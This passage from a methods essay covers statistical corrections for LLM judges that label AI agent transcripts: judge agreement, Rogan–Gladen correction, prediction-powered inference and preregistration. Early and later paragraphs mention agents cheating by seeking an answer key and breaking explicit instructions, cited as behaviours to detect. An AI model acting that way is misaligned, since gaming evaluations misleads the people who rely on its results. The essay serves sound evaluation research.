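If reviewers found the cheating cases in a labelled set through unusual scores, a judge could do well on that set by recognising successful cheating. It might still miss a failed attempt to find the answer key, which is the same behaviour. If a researcher then used the judge to test whether cheating raises scores, its errors would create part of the link between the two, even if the judge never saw the scores. The same concern applies to large reviewed collections, such as METR's MALT dataset, to the extent that reviewers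 used unusual scores to find cases. A researcher can reduce the problem by adding random runs with ordinary scores and recording how each case was found.

### When judges agree with one another

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes compare judges with each other instead. Ma and colleagues had Gemini and Qwen judge every run in their benchmark again. The agents' rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on the choice of judge. But the same models disagreed widely on how many of the 100 human-labelled runs to pass, so the stable rankings don't show how often the agents succeed.

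Judges can also agree on the wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues' study, at least four of the five published methods misjudged the same run in 8.4% of cases when they used Qwen and 5.2% when they used GPT. A researcher who took a majority vote of the five would have accepted all of these errors, and the near-unanimous votes would have made them look especially trustworthy.

Using judges from different model families helps, because only 22 runs appear in both groups of errors, less than half of the GPT group and under a third of the Qwen group. If judges from the two families disagree about a run, at least one is wrong, and the researcher can ask a person to read it. She can be more confident when they agree, but she can't be certain, because both groups of judges were wrong about those 22 runs, including 17 in which they passed an agent that had failed.

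A second judge therefore helps find doubtful labels and test whether a result depends on the choice of judge. Checking whether the labels the judges agree on are correct requires people or evidence from outside the transcript, such as the hidden tests in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment.

### Agreement and the effect of the outcome

The judges compared with human labels did best when they had a specific event to find. The planted-fault tests showed a similar pattern, with Mohammadi's step-checking judge catching every skipped check but missing most invented promises. In the human comparisons, Choudhury and colleagues' judge could point to an edit or a message, while Ma and colleagues' user judge did badly at deciding whether a whole conversation was acceptable.

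The three studies also found that judges are often wrong about whether a run succeeded. Judges misjudged 9% to 24% of the phone runs and 13% to 20% of Ma and colleagues' runs. Brown and colleagues' judges were wrong at least as often, even without misleading notes. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly, but no judge in the three studies was accurate enough for its verdict to be treated as fact.

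Results conflict slightly on whether it helps to show a judge the agent's reasoning. Ghafouri found that the reasoning made misreported values harder to catch. When Wang and colleagues added it to a judge that saw only three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8%, and Qwen's didn't change. The reasoning may have given GPT-5-mini information about what happened between the screenshots, which Ghafouri's judges already had from the tool outputs. If so, reasoning is most useful when other evidence is missing, but that is also when a judge is least able to check it.

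These comparisons don't show whether judges make different errors on passed and failed runs, a question the controlled experiments also leave open. Choudhury and colleagues withheld the test results from their judge, which removes the most direct cause of such a difference. But they don't report the judge's errors separately for passed and failed tasks, and with about four errors across the three labels, that comparison would have told them very little.

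Finding such a difference takes a much larger sample. If a judge catches 90% of true cases in passed runs but only 70% in failed runs, a researcher would need about 62 transcripts with the behaviour in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the behaviour occurs in a quarter of all runs, she would have to label about 250 passed runs and 250 failed ones, ten times as many transcripts as Choudhury and colleagues used.

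## From judge labels to claims about behaviour

Suppose a blind judge applies the `tested_fix` rubric to 1,000 runs and answers "yes" for 38% of them. On the validation sample, its sensitivity was 0.80 and its specificity 0.90. Because the judge makes mistakes in both directions, the share of runs in which agents tested their fix may differ from 38%. The researcher can estimate the true share from the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

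### Correcting a single rate

Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of runs flagged gives the true rate:

```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)
            / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

          = (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40
```

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the uncorrected rate is too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 33%. If agents tested their fix in 10% of runs, the judge would flag 17% of runs, and if they tested it in 80%, the judge would flag 66%.

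The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. If the judge's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 44%, and if it were 0.85, the rate would be 35%. A confidence interval therefore has to allow for chance in the validation sample as well as in the judged runs. Lee and colleagues use this variance, to which they add small-sample adjustments:

```
variance = [ f(1 − f)/n
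             + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m0
             + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m1 ]
           / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²
```

Here f is the flagged rate among n judged runs, p is the corrected rate, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of runs with and without the behaviour in a separate validation sample. With m1 = 80 and m0 = 120, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 32% to 48%. An interval based on the flagged rate alone would run from 35% to 41%, which looks far more precise because it is calculated as if the judge made no errors.

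Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. That example is unusually favourable because its corrected rate is zero and the formula cuts the interval off at zero. For the judge above, an interval that narrow would take about 370 human labels, even with an unlimited number of judged runs.

The correction can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the researcher had drawn her 200 labelled runs at random from the 1,000 and used only those labels, her margin of error would have been about seven points, compared with eight for the corrected rate. The correction is more useful when the labelled runs are not a random sample, for example because she added runs likely to show the behaviour. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the labelled runs contain a different mix of cases from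 the full set, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether the behaviour is present.

The formula becomes unreliable when one of the error rates is estimated from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the human labels included only three items that didn't exist, so the estimate of specificity came from those three. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

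A corrected rate can fall below zero even with better data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. At that specificity, it would flag about 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar. The corrected rate would be negative whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%, so the study sets it to zero in those cases. The behaviour may still occur when the rate is set to zero, because the judge can't distinguish it from its own false alarms.

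### Correcting each group separately

A researcher comparing passed and failed runs needs the judge's error rates for each group. The hypothetical informed judge described earlier, which saw the outcomes, flagged 48% of passed runs and 31% of failed runs, although agents had checked their work in 40% of the runs in each group. Its sensitivity and specificity were 0.90 and 0.80 on passed runs, and 0.70 and 0.95 on failed runs. Averaged over the two equal-sized groups, its sensitivity was 0.80 and its specificity was 0.875.

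| | Passed runs | Failed runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 48% | 31% | 17 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Corrected with the pooled error rates | 52.6% | 27.4% | 25.2 points |

The pooled correction increases the false gap from 17 points to about 25. It divides the gap by 0.675, the pooled sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This would be right if the judge had the same error rates in both groups, because its errors would then have shrunk the true gap. Here the error rates differ between the groups, and that difference created the gap.

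Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real judges. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. A judge based on Mistral Large made Gemma 3 look 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma 3 looked 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the same correction made Gemma 3 look 22 points less accurate.

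Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the estimate almost uninformative. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference between the models ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. The judge's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added up to only 1.09, where random guessing gives 1. The correction divides by the difference, 0.09, which multiplies small errors by about eleven.

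Fiedler recommends checking whether the sum of sensitivity and specificity differs between the groups before sharing error rates. A clear difference is a good reason not to share them, but a small difference doesn't show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for this difference included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still produced false gaps of 6 and 9 points. The hypothetical informed judge would also show only a small difference, with sums of 1.70 and 1.65, because its higher sensitivity on passed runs nearly offsets its lower specificity. The researcher should compare sensitivity and specificity separately between the groups.

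### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a correction that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels every run, people label a random subset, and the average difference between the two sets of labels corrects the judge's overall rate:

```
estimate = judge's rate on all runs
           + average (human label − judge's label) on the subset
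```

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 38% of 1,000 runs. Suppose annotators label a random 200 of them and find that agents tested their fix in 82. The judge flags 66 of those 82 and 12 of the other 118, or 78 in all.

```
estimate = 0.38 + (82 − 78) / 200 = 0.40
```

The 95% interval is about 34% to 46%. The 200 human labels alone would give 41%, with an interval from 34% to 48%, so using the judge makes the estimate slightly more precise. The correction would be right on average even if the judge were very inaccurate, because the method makes no assumptions about how the judge's errors arise. However, the human-labelled runs must be a random subset. If the annotators labelled only runs that the judge had flagged, the difference between the judge's labels and theirs would include its false alarms but none of the cases it missed.

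A terrible judge can still make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. In Fiedler's notation, the same example becomes

```
estimate = human rate on the subset
           + weight × (judge's rate on all runs
                       − judge's rate on the subset)

         = 0.41 + weight × (0.38 − 0.39)
```

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate of 40%, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.7. It approaches zero as the judge's labels become less informative, so this method works better with poor judges than the Rogan–Gladen correction does. In Fiedler's biology comparison, only this method identified Gemma as more accurate, though with Mistral Large as the judge it estimated the gap at 15 points instead of 4.8.

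A judge can save only a limited amount of human labour this way. When the true rate is 40%, a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 can at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many runs it labels.

GLIDE's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a software library, tests these methods on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 AI agent transcripts that experts labelled for whether the agent's behaviour posed a security risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same transcripts with a two-sentence instruction and no detailed rubric. It flagged 65.5% as unsafe, while the experts flagged 52.5%, and its kappa with them was 0.57.

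The published rates cover 566 conversations, because the analysis drops those on which the judge gave no verdict. They imply that the judge missed 23 of the 297 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 97 of the 269 safe ones. A 90% interval for the share of unsafe conversations, based only on the judge's labels, would run from about 62% to 69% and exclude the experts' figure.

GLIDE then hid all but 100 of the human labels and calculated corrected 90% intervals, repeating this 1,000 times with different labels. The intervals contained the experts' figure about 90% of the time. The best version divided the conversations into five areas, such as finance and programming, and chose how many human labels to collect in each. With 100 human labels and the judge, it was as precise as about 157 human labels alone. The judge therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by about 57, which is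 useful but far from enough to replace the annotators.

R-Judge involves one overall rate. To compare passed and failed runs, the researcher would apply the correction to each group separately. For the hypothetical informed judge, the average human-minus-judge difference would be −8 points on passed runs and +9 on failed ones, which brings both rates back to 40%. With 500 runs and 100 random human labels in each group, the margin of error for the gap would be about 11 points, compared with 14 for human labels alone. That is small enough to rule out the false 17-point gap, but not a real gap of five or ten points.

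### Regressions with judge labels

Comparing two rates may not be enough, because passed and failed runs can differ in task difficulty, model and much else. Researchers often account for such differences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Labelling errors can badly affect its results. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but a 95% confidence interval based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

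Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, extends the idea of correcting with a random subset. The researcher decides in advance how likely each run is to receive a human label, and every run must have some chance. She then trains a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information about the run, always making predictions for runs that she left out of the training. Each run gets a corrected value:

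```
without a human label:  prediction
with a human label:     prediction
                        + (human label − prediction)
                          / chance of receiving a human label
```

In the simplest case, the prediction is the judge's own label, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose each run has a one-in-five chance of receiving a human label. If the judge says "no" and the annotator says "yes", the corrected value is 0 + 1/0.2 = 5. The value is this large because, for each labelled run with this mistake, there are about four unlabelled runs where the judge made the same mistake and the value stays at 0. The average over the five is 1, which is correct. The researcher then uses the corrected values in her regression in place of the judge's labels.

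Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model had labelled 500 texts for misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. When they estimated the share of misinformation, 95% intervals based on the model's labels contained the true share 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels, their corrected intervals contained it 96.2% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 when they used the human labels alone.

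The 2023 version of the method requires the judge's label to be the outcome of the regression, so a researcher can't use it directly to predict success from testing. She can instead ask whether testing is more common in passed runs, using the run's success and the task's difficulty as explanatory factors. In the earlier example, where easy tasks were easier both to pass and to check, this regression would find no link between checking and success once it accounted for difficulty. According to the lecture notes *LLMs for Social Science*, the approach also works when machine labels are the explanatory factor.

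Unequal chances of selection can make the results unstable. The earlier sample included only one in 20 of the runs that a keyword search hadn't marked, so a single case that the judge missed among them would receive a value of 20. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning usually makes better use of human labels than prediction-powered inference, but sometimes behaves erratically. This kind of weighting may be the reason. Researchers can reduce the risk by avoiding very small chances of selection for any group of runs.

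### Small samples, repeated tasks and rare behaviours

Validation samples often contain few examples of the behaviour, which leaves the judge's sensitivity uncertain, and correcting the flagged rate for judge error can't remove that uncertainty. If a judge catches 16 of 20 true cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. If the judge flags 38% of runs and its specificity is 90%, the corrected rate would be 61% at the low end of that interval and 33% at the high end.

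Repeated runs of the same task make the sample smaller than it looks. Imagine 200 labelled runs that come from 20 tasks, with ten runs each. If the correlation between the labels of two runs of the same task is 0.5, the 200 runs provide about as much information as 36 independent ones:

```
200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 36
```

A common solution is to recalculate the result thousands of times, each time randomly drawing whole tasks instead of individual runs. The study of AI reviewers did this with its 82 papers, because pairs of items about the same paper are not independent. Each of the 10,000 rounds also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the interval included uncertainty from the validation sample. The calculation still assumed that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

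When a behaviour is rare, a judge's false positives can outnumber its true positives. Suppose agents break an explicit instruction in 2% of 1,000 runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 16 of the 20 true cases and 49 of the 980 other runs. Only about a quarter of its 65 flags are correct, and the flagged rate of 6.5% is more than three times the true rate.

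The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 2% if the researcher knows the specificity exactly. If she estimates it at 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate falls below zero. A sample of 100 runs that humans labelled as not showing the behaviour is too small to distinguish these two values, because a judge that leaves 95 of them unflagged could have a true specificity anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

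A more practical method is to have people read all 65 flagged runs, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they find no cases in 200 of the 935 unflagged runs, there could still be about a dozen among the unread runs. The researcher could then report that agents broke the instruction in about 1.6% to 2.8% of the runs. If people read only the flagged runs, she could report the 1.6% as a minimum.

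### Choosing the prompt that gives the wanted result

These corrections assume that the researcher chose the judge and its prompt without regard to the result she wanted. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured what can happen when that assumption fails. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies, using 18 language models and at least five prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared the results with those from human labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

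When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference 94.4% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it 98.1% of the time, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction 68.3% of the time. A researcher could therefore support almost any conclusion by trying enough plausible judges and reporting only one.

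The 94.4% is less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations, compared with 20 rubric wordings in the earlier example. Using only the seven best models, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference 69.7% of the time.

The results for honest researchers are more worrying. With GPT-4o and a single prompt chosen at random, the labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels on the same texts showed none. They also missed 32% of the differences the human labels showed. Baumann and colleagues combine these errors into an overall risk of 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. Neither high accuracy nor strong agreement between the human annotators reliably prevented these errors.

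These figures may not apply to agent transcripts. The models are now old, and the texts were mostly short items such as tweets and news articles. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a keyword with texts that didn't, so the judge could see each text's group. That could easily cause differential error, much as an outcome leak would. Some of the human results were also close to the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can alter the conclusion.

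Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, along with the model, prompt and settings. After freezing her judge, a researcher should write down her planned analysis, including the correction method, before she opens the outcomes file. She can also name two or three alternative judges in advance and report the results from all of them, so that readers can see whether the agent's testing predicts success with one judge but not with the others.

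Fixing the prompt in advance prevents a researcher from choosing one that gives a favourable result, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. The 26% false-positive rate for GPT-4o came from prompts that weren't selected for their results. Human labels are still necessary, and Baumann and colleagues found that using them alone often worked best. With 100 human labels and no judge, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Correction methods such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, but they missed many more real differences than uncorrected judge labels did.

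This conflicts somewhat with the gains that GLIDE and Egami and colleagues report. The results may differ because GLIDE estimated one overall rate with a fairly informative judge, while Baumann and colleagues tested thousands of differences with judges of very uneven quality. A researcher can check whether the judge helps in her case by calculating her estimate and its interval from the human labels alone, then again with the judge added. If the judge hardly narrows the interval, she should rely on the human labels.

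Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, that researchers must collect validation data and model the labelling errors, and that those who can't shouldn't use a language model for the task. That standard is right for estimating rates and comparing groups, but too strict for finding examples, because a person can read a flagged transcript and confirm that the behaviour occurred.

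### From a link to a cause

Even perfect labels can only show that testing and success occur together. Comparing attempts at the same task, as Mehtiyev and Assunção did, removes differences in difficulty but not differences between models.

To show that testing causes success, a researcher has to change how much agents test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) revised four models' prompts to change how the models wrote tests. It paired each of 2,000 new runs with a run by the same model on the same task under the original prompt. The official tests determined whether each run succeeded, so the comparison of success rates didn't depend on a judge.

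The judge's accuracy matters when a researcher wants to attribute a change in success to a behaviour. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of runs in which agents test their fix from 40% to 70%, and raises the success rate by three points. If the prompt affects success only through testing, then testing raises the chance of success by 3/0.30 = 10 points in the runs where the agent tested because of the prompt. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would measure the increase in testing as 21 points instead of 30, which would inflate the estimated effect to about 14 points.

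The prompt may also make agents more careful in other ways, such as rereading the task. In that case the experiment measures the effect of the prompt, not of testing alone. A judge can help by labelling those behaviours too, provided these labels are validated in the same way.

| Claim | Example | Validation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | Some agents submit a fix without testing it | A person confirms the behaviour in at least one transcript. An absence of flags doesn't show that it never happens. |
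| How often it happens | Agents test their fix in 40% of runs | Human labels on a random sample that includes unflagged runs, and a corrected rate with an interval that covers the judge's errors |
| It happens more in model A than in model B | Model A tests its fixes more often | The same tasks for both models, a judge and annotators who can't see the model names, and human labels and a separate correction for each model |
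| It is linked to success | Agents test more often in passed runs | A judge and annotators blind to outcomes, a definition of the behaviour that doesn't include the outcome, human labels and a separate correction for passed and failed runs, and comparisons that account for task and model |
| It causes success | Testing makes agents more likely to pass | An experiment that changes the behaviour on the same tasks and models, an independent test of success, human labels from both conditions to measure how much the behaviour changed, and a check for other changes that could explain the result |
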